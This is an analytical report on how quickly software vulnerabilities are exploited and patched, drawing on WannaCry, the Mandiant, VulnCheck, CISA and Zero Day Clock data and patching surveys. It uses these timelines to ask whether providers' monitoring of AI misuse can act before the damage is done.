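# How fast vulnerabilities are exploited, how slowly they are patched, and whether monitoring of AI models can act in time

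## The dates in a vulnerability's life and the question they raise

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner did not intend, such as read private files or take control of the machine. Software makers publish patches, which are corrected versions of the faulty code, but computer owners often take weeks or months to install them, and attackers work in that interval. AI models can now do much of the skilled work of turning a flaw into an attack. Companies that offer such models can release a capable model and rely on catching the people who misuse it, or they can restrict it beforehand because catching people would come too late. Which of these makes sense depends largely on a few dates in the life of a vulnerability and the time between them.

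### Terms

The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, defines the word in its glossary, *Terminology*, to include flaws in hardware and services as well as programs. Each flaw in the catalogue has a number, and the public entry under that number is its CVE record. In *SoK*, a survey of what AI can do in this field, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

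An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A proof of concept only shows that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash, without giving anyone control. The distinction matters for counting attacks. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. SecurityWeek reports that a flaw qualifies if someone has tried to attack a decoy machine with it, even unsuccessfully, but not if there is only a published proof of concept.

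A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch for it exists. An N-day is publicly known and has a patch, but is still present on systems whose owners have not installed the patch. The same flaw can be a zero-day one year and an N-day the next.

A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the software before and after can see where the fault was. This comparison is called patch diffing, and because of it, publishing a fix also informs attackers. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, argue that this makes N-days in some ways the more dangerous kind of vulnerability, even though a fix is available. They use the term "patch gap" for the time when a fix is public but some devices still lack it. Patch diffing used to be slow, specialized work, which protected people who were late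 to install fixes.

### From discovery to installation

In the orderly case, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms it, writes and tests a fix, and releases a patch. The CVE record appears at about the same time, and owners install the patch over the following days or months. The researcher usually gives the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days according to Lbath and colleagues, before publishing the details. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

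Many cases are less orderly. Open-source projects often write their fixes in public, so anyone can read the corrected code before a finished release is available to install. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues examined, the median wait for a release was 19 days, and Firefox is quick by industry standards. Sometimes the disclosure comes before the fixed release. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced vulnerabilities in Maven, a large collection of packages for the Java programming language. In roughly four cases out of five, a fixed release was ready when the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. For the other 106, no fixed release was ready, and projects that relied on the package waited weeks to months for one.

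Attacks have no fixed place in this order. *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*, a paper from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, models the life of a vulnerability as six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Of the 720 possible orders, 70 remain after the model discards those that make no sense, such as a fix being ready before the maker knows of the flaw, or an exploit becoming public while the public remains unaware of the flaw. Attacks begin before a fix is ready in 32 of the 70, between the fix and its deployment in 19, and after deployment in the other 19. These counts do not show how often each order occurs in practice.

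Attacks at the early end do happen, though, and can go unnoticed for a long time. Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) recounts their finding that these hidden attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. A few attackers may use a flaw secretly for a year before many more exploit it in the weeks after disclosure. But eighteen cases is a small sample, and Bilge and Dumitraş's study predates current AI by many years.

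### WannaCry, day by day

The flaw behind the best-known N-day attack illustrates most of these dates. Schneier (2017), in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, writes that the US government, most likely the National Security Agency (NSA), found the vulnerability in Windows file-sharing code sometime before 2014. Instead of reporting it, the NSA built an exploit, EternalBlue, which it used for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then stole the tool. Schneier writes that the NSA alerted Microsoft when it realized this. The date of that warning is not public, and Microsoft declined to confirm who had sent it, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

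Microsoft (2017) released the patch in bulletin MS17-010 on 14 March 2017 (day 0). The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April (day 31). The first criminals to spread malware with it at scale wanted computing power. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates the start of their campaign to 2 May (day 49) at the latest, and possibly as early as 24 April (day 41). Victims' computers slowed down and lost access to shared Windows resources, but displayed no ransom demand. When Proofpoint's researchers connected a vulnerable computer to the open internet, the malware took it over within 20 minutes.

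WannaCry struck on 12 May, day 59. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread between computers on its own. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, says it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England's health service, it locked 34 hospital trusts and 595 family-doctor practices out of their devices, and another 46 trusts reported disruption. The health service counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,494.

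Old, unsupported computers were a minority of the infected machines, though they got much of the blame at the time. Most of the infected devices in the English health service ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. The service's technology body had sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install it, but it had no formal way to check whether they had. The delay was not unusual. techpartner.news' *Windows 7 makes up two-thirds of machines infected by WannaCry* cites a Verizon survey from the same year in which half of organizations took about three months to install major security patches. At that pace, more than half would still have been exposed on day 59.

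Many computers remained vulnerable after the WannaCry attack. By the evening of day 61, after a weekend of emergency work, 44% of England's family-doctor practices had applied the necessary patches. On 27 June, day 105, the NotPetya malware also used EternalBlue, causing damage that *Software is infrastructure* (2025) estimates at more than 10 billion US dollars. A year after WannaCry, the security company Avast still found the vulnerability on 29% of computers, Tech Monitor reported.

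### Which interval a number measures

WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch, a figure easily misread as the time attackers took to exploit the flaw. The mining campaign used the flaw at least ten days before WannaCry did, and the NSA had used it years earlier. Microsoft fixed a neighbouring flaw in the same bulletin, and Symantec's *Buckeye* found that an espionage group had attacked that one on 31 March 2016, almost a year before the patch. The figure for a single flaw can therefore differ greatly depending on which two events are used to measure it.

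| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | For the flaw WannaCry used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's time to fix | The maker learns of the flaw | The maker releases a patch | Unknown |
| Time to public exploit | The patch comes out | Exploit code becomes public | 31 days |
| Time to exploit | The patch or the disclosure comes out | The first known attack occurs | 49 days or fewer for criminals; below zero if the NSA's use counts |
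| Time to patch | The patch comes out | The owner of a given system installs it | More than 58 days on every machine that WannaCry infected and the March patch would have protected |
| Patch gap | The fix becomes public, in a release or in open source code | The owner of a given system installs it | The same as time to patch, since Microsoft's fix and release came together |

A negative time to exploit means that the attack preceded the patch. People use the names for these intervals inconsistently. A 2015 framework that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy build on uses "time to patch" for the maker's interval, from the report to the solution, and "time of exposure" for the owner's delay. In this report, "time to patch" means the owner's delay, though some surveys measure it from the day a scanner detects the flaw rather than from the patch's release.

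Public records lack the dates needed to calculate some of the intervals. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy assembled 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and looked for every date in the sequence. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the vulnerabilities and a dated patch for 15.7%, but found no record of when someone told the maker about any of them.

### When watching for misuse is enough

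In post-deployment monitoring, a provider watches how people use its released AI model in order to detect misuse, stop it and improve the safeguards. If the model runs on the provider's servers, every request and answer passes through them. Automated filters can flag a suspicious exchange, staff can investigate it and close the account, and the provider can train the filters on what it learned. Unlike restrictions set in advance, monitoring can act only after somebody has started to misuse the model. It also requires the provider to be able to see the exchanges. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used.

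Reacting after the fact is a sensible way to deal with many harms. Banks do it with card fraud, where they can often reverse the payment. A provider can leave a harm to monitoring only if it sees and stops the misuse before most of the damage happens, or if someone can undo the damage.

The first condition compares two times, both measured from the first misuse of the model. Let *d* be the time until the provider detects the misuse, *s* the further time until it stops the resulting damage, and *h* the time by which half of the damage would have occurred if nobody had intervened. Monitoring is fast enough when *d* + *s* is less than *h*. Closing an account may not stop the damage, because a user who already has a working exploit can keep it, sell it or publish it.

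EternalBlue illustrates the difficulty, although no AI was involved. The NSA noticed the theft and warned Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the exploit leaked. It is hard to imagine a much better response from someone who has lost control of a dangerous tool. Schneier thinks this response averted a true disaster, which seems right. But enough machines remained unpatched for WannaCry and NotPetya to spread, because the NSA could not take the exploit back and Microsoft could not make everyone install the patch.

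The response on 12 May was faster. English trusts reported the first problems in the late morning, and that evening a security researcher found and activated a kill-switch, a mechanism in the malware that made it stop locking devices. This may meet the first condition, because the National Audit Office judged that the attack could have caused more disruption if the kill-switch had not been activated. But it depended on the malware having a kill-switch, which nobody can plan on. The result on the second condition is mixed. Staff restored systems and re-entered records by hand, and no health organization reported harm to patients or stolen data. But restoring the systems could not undo the cancelled appointments, which included at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer.

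Applying the test to AI and software vulnerabilities requires four quantities, including the time to exploit and the time to patch. Together, these two determine how many systems are still vulnerable when attacks begin. If attacks start on day 5 and the typical owner installs the patch on day 30, most systems are vulnerable when attacks start. Estimates of the time to exploit differ. Lbath and colleagues compare an estimate by the security firm Mandiant, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 in 2025, with CISA's catalogue, where the delay has not shortened since 2022.

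The third quantity is AI's effect on each of those times. AI could help either side, since a model that helps an attacker write an exploit can also help a maker write the fix or an owner test it before installing. The fourth is the time monitoring takes, *d* + *s* above. The provider has one advantage over other defenders because it can start when a user first asks the model for help, before the exploit exists. That lead would have been long when an expert needed several weeks to write an exploit, but it shrinks as models get faster at the work.

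## Measuring how soon vulnerabilities are exploited

Security firms and government agencies estimate when a flaw was first exploited from investigations of break-ins, decoy machines and victims' reports, because nobody records the moment it happens. They then count the days between that date and another event, such as the flaw's disclosure. Their figures for 2025 range from 7 days before the chosen event to 120 days after it. Both figures may well be correct, because they count from different events and cover different flaws, and one is a mean while the other is a median.

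All the series leave out the great majority of vulnerabilities because they include only those known to have been exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared the number of vulnerabilities with new evidence of exploitation to the number of new CVE records. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026. A short time to exploit therefore means that attackers are quick to use the few vulnerabilities they exploit, but it doesn't show how likely they are to exploit a particular one.

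### Mandiant's average

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has figures going back to 2018. According to Pernet in TechRepublic, it defines time to exploit as the average time attackers take to exploit a vulnerability, before or after a patch is released. The count runs from the patch to the first known attack, so it is negative when the attack comes first. The mean was 63 days for 2018–19, then 44, then 32 for 2021–22, and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives minus 1 for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025.

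The words "before or after" mean that the average includes zero-days. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024), a notice that the community manager matthewnichols posted on Google's security forum, describes the 2023 sample as 138 vulnerabilities disclosed that year, 97 of them zero-days and 41 N-days. Each zero-day counts as a negative number of days, and only these negative values can bring the mean below zero.

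The mean time to exploitation across zero-days and N-days can fall when the share of zero-days grows, even if attackers work no faster. Suppose attackers exploit 60 zero-days, each 20 days before its patch, and 40 N-days, each 40 days after. The mean is plus 4 days. If the next year brings 80 zero-days and 20 N-days with the same delays, the mean is minus 8 days.

The share of zero-days in Mandiant's cases did rise, from 61–62% in earlier years to 70% in 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* lists both this rise and faster exploitation of N-days as reasons for the drop from 32 days to 5. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also found that most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 began as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022, according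 to Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024).

The number of zero-days rises in some years and falls in others, though. In *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, Stone and Sadowski (2024) counted 97 in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022 but fewer than the record 106 in 2021. A year's count also depends on who makes it and when. Mandiant had earlier counted 81 for 2021, and warned that it might need to add to its research as investigators discovered past incidents.

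A mean is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. Mandiant excluded 15 flaws with unusually long delays from its 2023 calculation. Including them would have raised the mean from 5 days to 47, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, which is more than the 32 days of the previous period. Whether the mean fell in 2023 therefore depends on Mandiant having trimmed the earlier years in the same way. The dates are also imprecise. CPO Magazine notes that reports often omit the date of first exploitation or give only the month or quarter. Such errors hardly matter when the mean is 63 days, but they make it unwise to read much into the change from minus 1 to minus 7.

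*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) takes the latest figure to mean that "exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", which is fair if "routinely" means "often". But the series records only the first attack on each flaw, so it doesn't show that patches now come too late to help. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server that at least two groups exploited before the patch came out in late July 2025 and three more exploited afterwards. This flaw counts as a negative number in Mandiant's average, but an owner who installed the patch on the first day had a chance of keeping out the three later groups.

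The 2023 mean of 5 days also doesn't measure how quickly attackers exploit zero-days, because early and late attacks partly cancel out in the average. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* presents the mean as if it did.

### The share attacked by the day of publication

VulnCheck, a firm that keeps a larger catalogue of exploited flaws than CISA's, measures time to exploitation from the publication of the CVE record. Its main figure is the percentage of flaws that attackers had used on or before publication day, among those for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in a given year. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025. It fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026.

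Garrity points out that not all of these are zero-days. A maker may release a patch before the CVE record is published. An attack between the two dates counts as exploitation before publication by this measure, but as exploitation after the patch by Mandiant's. Reporting habits also affect the share. Operating-system makers such as Microsoft and Apple often announce a flaw and its exploitation together, so the flaw counts as exploited on day zero. When a firm notices attacks on a flaw that has no CVE number and then has a record issued for it, that adds another case of exploitation before publication.

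The full distribution is more informative than the share. The figures below come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). For each period, the top row includes two flaws that had no published record.

| From CVE record to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
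| 32–365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2–4 years | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80 between these two periods, and Garrity writes that vulnerabilities appear to be reaching the catalogue faster. But the share that attackers exploited within 31 days barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell because the share of flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% to 30%. A surge in new records could lower that share even if attackers were no faster, because they would have more recent flaws to choose from. The number of records grew by 45% from one half-year to the next.

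Garrity also grouped exploited flaws by the half-year in which their records came out. Roughly 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The count barely changed even though disclosures grew a lot over the period, but the 2026 figure may still rise because evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

### How long until CISA lists a flaw

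Two further series, both from the security company Rapid7, track the median and mean time from a flaw's CVE record to the day CISA adds it to its catalogue. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5 (Rapid7, *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*, 2026). The mean is several times the median, so some flaws must have waited for months, and a change in the number of these slow cases can shift both figures.

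To exclude late listings, Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws that CISA had listed within 90 days of the record's publication. They used only records at least 104 days old, so that every flaw had the full 90 days to qualify. The median time from publication to listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with 2026 covering records published up to mid-July. CISA had listed between 24% and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day the record was published. Neither figure shows a trend. Because the median varied by as much as three days between years, Rapid7's single drop of three and a half days seems weaker evidence of a trend.

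This is the best evidence against a recent speed-up, but CISA may list a flaw long after the attack that prompted the listing. If attackers went from exploiting flaws on day 4 to exploiting them on day 1 while CISA kept listing them on day 5, the median would not change. In most cases VulnCheck had found evidence of exploitation sooner than CISA, often by days or months and occasionally by years. Investigators of single incidents may also discover attacks late. Victims of one 2025 campaign against Oracle's business software received extortion emails in September, and Mandiant then found signs of successful exploitation from August.

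The 90-day limit can also hide a speed-up. If attackers used to exploit some flaws after four months and now exploit them after two weeks, those flaws would newly enter the sample but might shift the median by only a day or so. CISA's catalogue is also selective. It gained 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck's gained 884. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed 12 of them. The flat trend therefore holds for flaws that CISA considers important and learns about quickly, but it is less certain for the rest.

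### The Zero Day Clock

The steepest fall in time to exploitation appears on the Zero Day Clock website. Well-known security figures have signed the site's call to action, including Bruce Schneier and Jeff Moss, the founder of the DEF CON hacking conference. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains how to rebuild the numbers from public data. The project groups flaws with confirmed exploitation by the year in their CVE number. It measures the delay from a flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest signal of exploitation, usually the date CISA or VulnCheck recorded it as exploited.

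The project excludes delays below minus 180 days, which it attributes mostly to records created long after the event. It then calculates a median and a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of values. The table shows its results as of May 2026. The last column comes from multiplying the project's own numbers and does not appear on its site.

| Year in CVE number | Exploited flaws | Median delay (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Share exploited by publication day | Flaws exploited by publication day |
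|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | about 52 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 613 | 22% | about 65 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 23% | about 83 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% | about 151 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 34% | about 153 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | about 212 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | about 298 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | about 261 |
| 2026 (part) | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | about 30 |

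A fall from more than two years to zero is hard to reconcile with Lbath and colleagues' series, which is flat from 2022 onwards. Differences in definitions explain much of the conflict.

| Series | Count starts | Count ends | Which flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Exploited flaws disclosed in the period, zero-days included | Mean: 63 days (2018–19) to about −7 (2025) |
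| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of exploitation | Flaws of any age with first evidence in the period | Share by publication day: 24%, 29%, 23%; median 120, then 80 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median: 8.5 to 5.0 days |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | Median: 2–5 days every year |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication in the US database | Earliest exploitation signal | Exploited flaws, by year of CVE number | Median: 771 days (2018) to 0 (2025) |

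### Why recent flaws always look faster

Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2018, but only about one year to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2025. All recorded attacks on the newer flaw are therefore quick ones, because slower attacks have not happened yet. Their absence makes the newest years look fast in any series that groups flaws by year of disclosure and counts everything known so far, an error called truncation.

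The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose attackers behave the same way every year and eventually exploit 100 of each year's flaws. They exploit 40 within a month of publication, including 20 on or before publication day, another 20 over the rest of the first year, and the last 40 at an even pace over the next four years. An analyst's estimate of how soon one year's flaws are exploited will then depend on when the analyst counts them.

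| Time since publication | Exploited flaws known so far | Median delay | Share exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | less than 1 day | 50% |
| 1 year | 60 | 16 days | 33% |
| 2 years | 70 | 23 days | 29% |
| 3 years | 80 | 38 days | 25% |
| 4 years | 90 | 122 days | 22% |
| 5 years or more | 100 | 206 days | 20% |

The median time to exploit is nearly seven months when measured after eight years, but less than a day when measured after one month. A chart combining all the years would therefore show the time to exploit falling sharply and the share of instant attacks rising sharply, even if vulnerabilities were being exploited no faster than before.

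The Zero Day Clock's chart has this shape. Its numbers for 2026 are almost entirely an artefact of truncation, since the project took them in May, when a flaw published that year could not show a delay of more than about 130 days. The mean of 2.4 days can only rise. Flaws published in 2025 were about ten months old on average. At that age, the invented example gives a median of about two weeks and a share of about a third, while the Clock reports 0 days and 54%. Different invented numbers would come closer, but truncation alone may not fully explain the Clock's 2025 figures.

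*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a critique of the EU's product-security law, redraws the Clock's data as survival curves. For each year of disclosure, a curve shows the fraction of eventually exploited flaws that attackers had not yet exploited after a given number of days. The curves drop sooner for recent years. But nobody can know yet which flaws disclosed in 2024 will eventually be exploited, so the curves for recent years cover only flaws exploited so far, and truncation pulls them down too. Mayoral-Vilches warns that the 2026 figures will change as the year goes on. The figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 will also change, but more slowly.

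One way around this problem is to follow every flaw for the same length of time, as Lbath and colleagues did. The other is to count the flaws that attackers had used by publication day instead of calculating their share, because the count hardly depends on how long ago the flaws were published. In the Clock's data, this count rose from about 153 for 2022 to 298 for 2024, which truncation does not explain, and then fell to 261.

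Part of the rise may reflect better coverage rather than more attacks. Garrity links the large increase in exploited flaws from 2024 to three security firms that began issuing far more CVE records for flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the website software. VulnCheck also gained new sources, including a network of sensors added in 2025. Some of the doubling is probably real growth, but these catalogues don't show how much, and in both VulnCheck's and the Clock's counts, any growth had ended by 2025.

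### The years before the catalogues

The early part of the Clock's curve has a separate problem because CISA opened its catalogue only in November 2021, and few others were tracking exploitation before then. A flaw from 2018 that entered the catalogue got a date from 2021 or later, even if criminals had been using it since its first week. A flaw listed on the catalogue's opening day has a delay of about 1,220 days if it was published in mid-2018, 860 days if in mid-2019, 490 if in mid-2020 and 125 if in mid-2021. These delays shrink by roughly a year for each later year of publication, regardless of how quickly attackers acted.

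The Clock's medians for the same years are 771, 485, 231 and 68. They are lower because the project fills in missing timestamps for older flaws with dates from a VulnCheck database of exploit code. The measured delay therefore ends with published code for some older flaws, but with evidence of an attack for newer ones. This is still probably better than using the day a catalogue opened. GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a page that compares several such catalogues, is stricter and measures time to listing only for CVE records published since 3 November 2021.

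Mayoral-Vilches tried to check the Clock against the EU's own vulnerability database. The median time from publication to listing was 202 days for flaws from 2021, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023, which seemed to show the same fall. But Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that 1,628 of the 1,632 exploited flaws in the European data were also in CISA's catalogue. The two lists are nearly the same, with different dates, and the 2021 figure mostly reflects the catalogue's late start. The late start doesn't explain the drop from 24 days to 5, but the 2022 flaws had a year longer to be listed than the 2023 ones. When Lbath and colleagues gave CISA's flaws from both years the same 90 days, the difference vanished.

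The Clock's forecasts depend mainly on the years with the weakest data. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the project's exponential decay curve accounts for 98% of the variation in the yearly medians and predicts a median of one day for 2028, yet the table already shows a median of half a day for 2024. The curve can fit well overall and still miss 2024 because the largest medians, here 771, 485 and 231 days, dominate a least-squares fit. It therefore matches the years before the catalogues very well but barely reflects the recent ones.

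### Exploit code is not an attack

In an earlier version of its method, Zero Day Clock could count the delay as ending when a proof-of-concept page was created on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It acknowledged that such code is not the same as a working attack tool. The current version no longer uses this source and includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation.

Recent figures show why that decision was right. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 numbers. AI-generated proofs of concept made up much of the growth in exploits, and some did not work. In 2025 VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws, of which 47.7%, or about 420, had 2025 numbers. Even if all of those had public code, they would be about 4% of the flaws with code. Some attackers also need no public code. About a third of the flaws that ransomware groups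 used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Lbath and colleagues found that the first public exploit code appeared a median of 1 to 2 days after the CVE record from 2020 to 2025, and 5 days after it in 2026. Someone who used the appearance of public code to measure when attacks begin would conclude that attackers had slowed down.

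jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock*, a critical essay by someone who works on the rival commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, found that the Clock's site defined the end of the delay in two ways, as confirmed exploitation and as the availability of an exploit. The essay also objects that CVE data do not contain the date of disclosure. If a record is published long after the flaw became public, an N-day looks like a zero-day. One record with a 1999 CVE number covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that had been public since 1983.

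The Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB listed 89. Most of the gap may come from the Clock's definition, which counts every flaw with a delay of zero or less as a zero-day, including those that makers patched before the CVE record appeared. The essay concludes that the chart mostly shows skewed data, but that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw numbers. Although the essay presents a competitor's view, its points about dates and early tracking are right, and anyone can check them.

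To its credit, the project publishes the rules that make such checks possible. But one rule, which discards delays below minus 180 days, works against the project's own message because it removes the longest secret campaigns along with the bad records. Bilge and Dumitraş found hidden attacks that lasted 312 days on average, so the rule might exclude a typical one.

### What the series support together

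The series agree more closely than their headline figures suggest when they use recent data and comparable flaws. In both VulnCheck's broad catalogue from 2024 to 2026 and the quickly listed part of CISA's narrower one from 2022 to 2026, the first known attack came on or before the day the CVE record was published for between 25% and 30% of exploited flaws. That share rose and fell with no clear trend. Among flaws added to CISA's catalogue within 90 days, the typical one was added in less than a week.

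Some flaws are first exploited long after disclosure, which the medians of zero days do not show. More than a third of the flaws that VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in 2025 had been public for over a year. The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the first two years after its disclosure. An organization that is slow to patch is therefore at risk immediately from some flaws and much later from others, and it is difficult to tell beforehand which ones will be exploited early.

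Exploitation has likely sped up since 2018. Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell for years before it turned negative, and its analysts also saw N-day attacks coming sooner. The size of the speed-up is uncertain because Mandiant's figures also reflect a growing share of zero-days, and the Clock's also reflect truncation and the late start of the catalogues. Most of the reported fall happened by 2023, before AI agents could have contributed much. The only series that gives every flaw the same amount of time to be exploited shows no change since 2022.

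An estimate of how many systems are still vulnerable when attacks begin therefore needs to use the spread of exploitation times, not a single average. In VulnCheck's 2025 figures, 29% of exploited flaws had been attacked by the day they were published, 38% within a month and 64% within a year. These shares depend somewhat on how many new flaws were available that year. They also count time from the publication of the CVE record, so owners whose supplier released the patch earlier had a little more time than the figures suggest.

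## Measuring how long organizations take to patch

Software makers typically take three to four months to fix a vulnerability after someone reports it. A release that includes the fix may come out immediately or a few weeks later. Installation usually takes another one to three months, though some computers never get the patch. The flaw normally stays secret while the maker works on it, so the delays after the fix becomes public are the most dangerous.

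### From report to release

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro, buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to the makers of the affected products, who have 120 days to fix the vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median stayed just under the deadline for eleven years, which suggests that makers plan around it and could perhaps go faster if they had to. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 cases.

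Google's Chrome team is quicker. It took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder, possibly because such reports often include a proof of concept that makes the flaw easy to reproduce.

This delay matters more if someone else finds the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance of a second discovery during a 110-day wait is under 2%. AI has probably made that estimate too low. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks of one another, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The maintainers of Linux now ask finders to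 treat any bug they found with AI as already public.

Once a fix is public, owners may still have to wait for a release that includes it. Xiao and colleagues found a median wait of 19 days for Firefox. Windows has no such gap, because Microsoft keeps its source code private and publishes the fix and the release together. Even owners who install a fix promptly can remain vulnerable, because some fixes don't fully remove the flaw. This was true of about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in one study that Lbath and colleagues cite.

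### Verizon's survey

The most widely quoted figures on patch installation come from the US telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches using records from police forces, incident-response firms and other contributors. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Its patching figures cover more than 13,000 organizations and only the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. The data come at least partly from companies such as Qualys and Tenable, whose scanners look for vulnerable software on their customers' machines.

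CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that all three of Verizon's main measures got worse.

| Measure | Previous year | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from detection to full patching | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of catalogue flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Catalogue flaws that the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |

The 43 days start when a scanner detects the flaw. If a laptop is switched off for two weeks after the patch comes out, or the scanner can't yet recognize the flaw, that time doesn't count. The delay since the patch's release is therefore longer than 43 days, by an amount that can't be calculated from Verizon's figure.

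A larger problem is that the 43-day median almost certainly covers only the flaws that organizations fully fixed. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, so they can hardly have fixed half of them within 43 days. The median therefore measures how long completed fixes took, rather than how long a typical flaw stays open.

### Survival curves and the long tail

Leaving out cases that are still open can badly distort the median time to patch. Suppose an organization has 100 vulnerable machines. It patches 40 of them on day 5 and 20 on day 30, and forgets the remaining 40. The median over the patched machines is 5 days, although the organization needed 30 days to patch half of the 100. If it later finds the forgotten machines and patches them on day 400, the median over patched machines rises from 5 days to 30, so the organization looks slower because it patched more machines.

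A survival curve, a method borrowed from medicine, avoids this problem by tracking every vulnerable machine from the same starting event, whether or not the owner ever patches it. Mayoral-Vilches drew such curves for exploitation. For patching, Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives four points on one, covering critical flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Share of machines still unpatched |
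|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 7 | 63% |
| 21 | 33% |
| 90 | 12% |

Owners had patched 15% of the machines before CISA listed the flaw. Half were patched by about day 13, estimated by linear interpolation between days 7 and 21. Owners patched a little over 4% of the remaining machines each day for the first three weeks, then about 1.5% a day. The machines that are easy to patch get patched early, so those left later are mostly difficult or forgotten ones.

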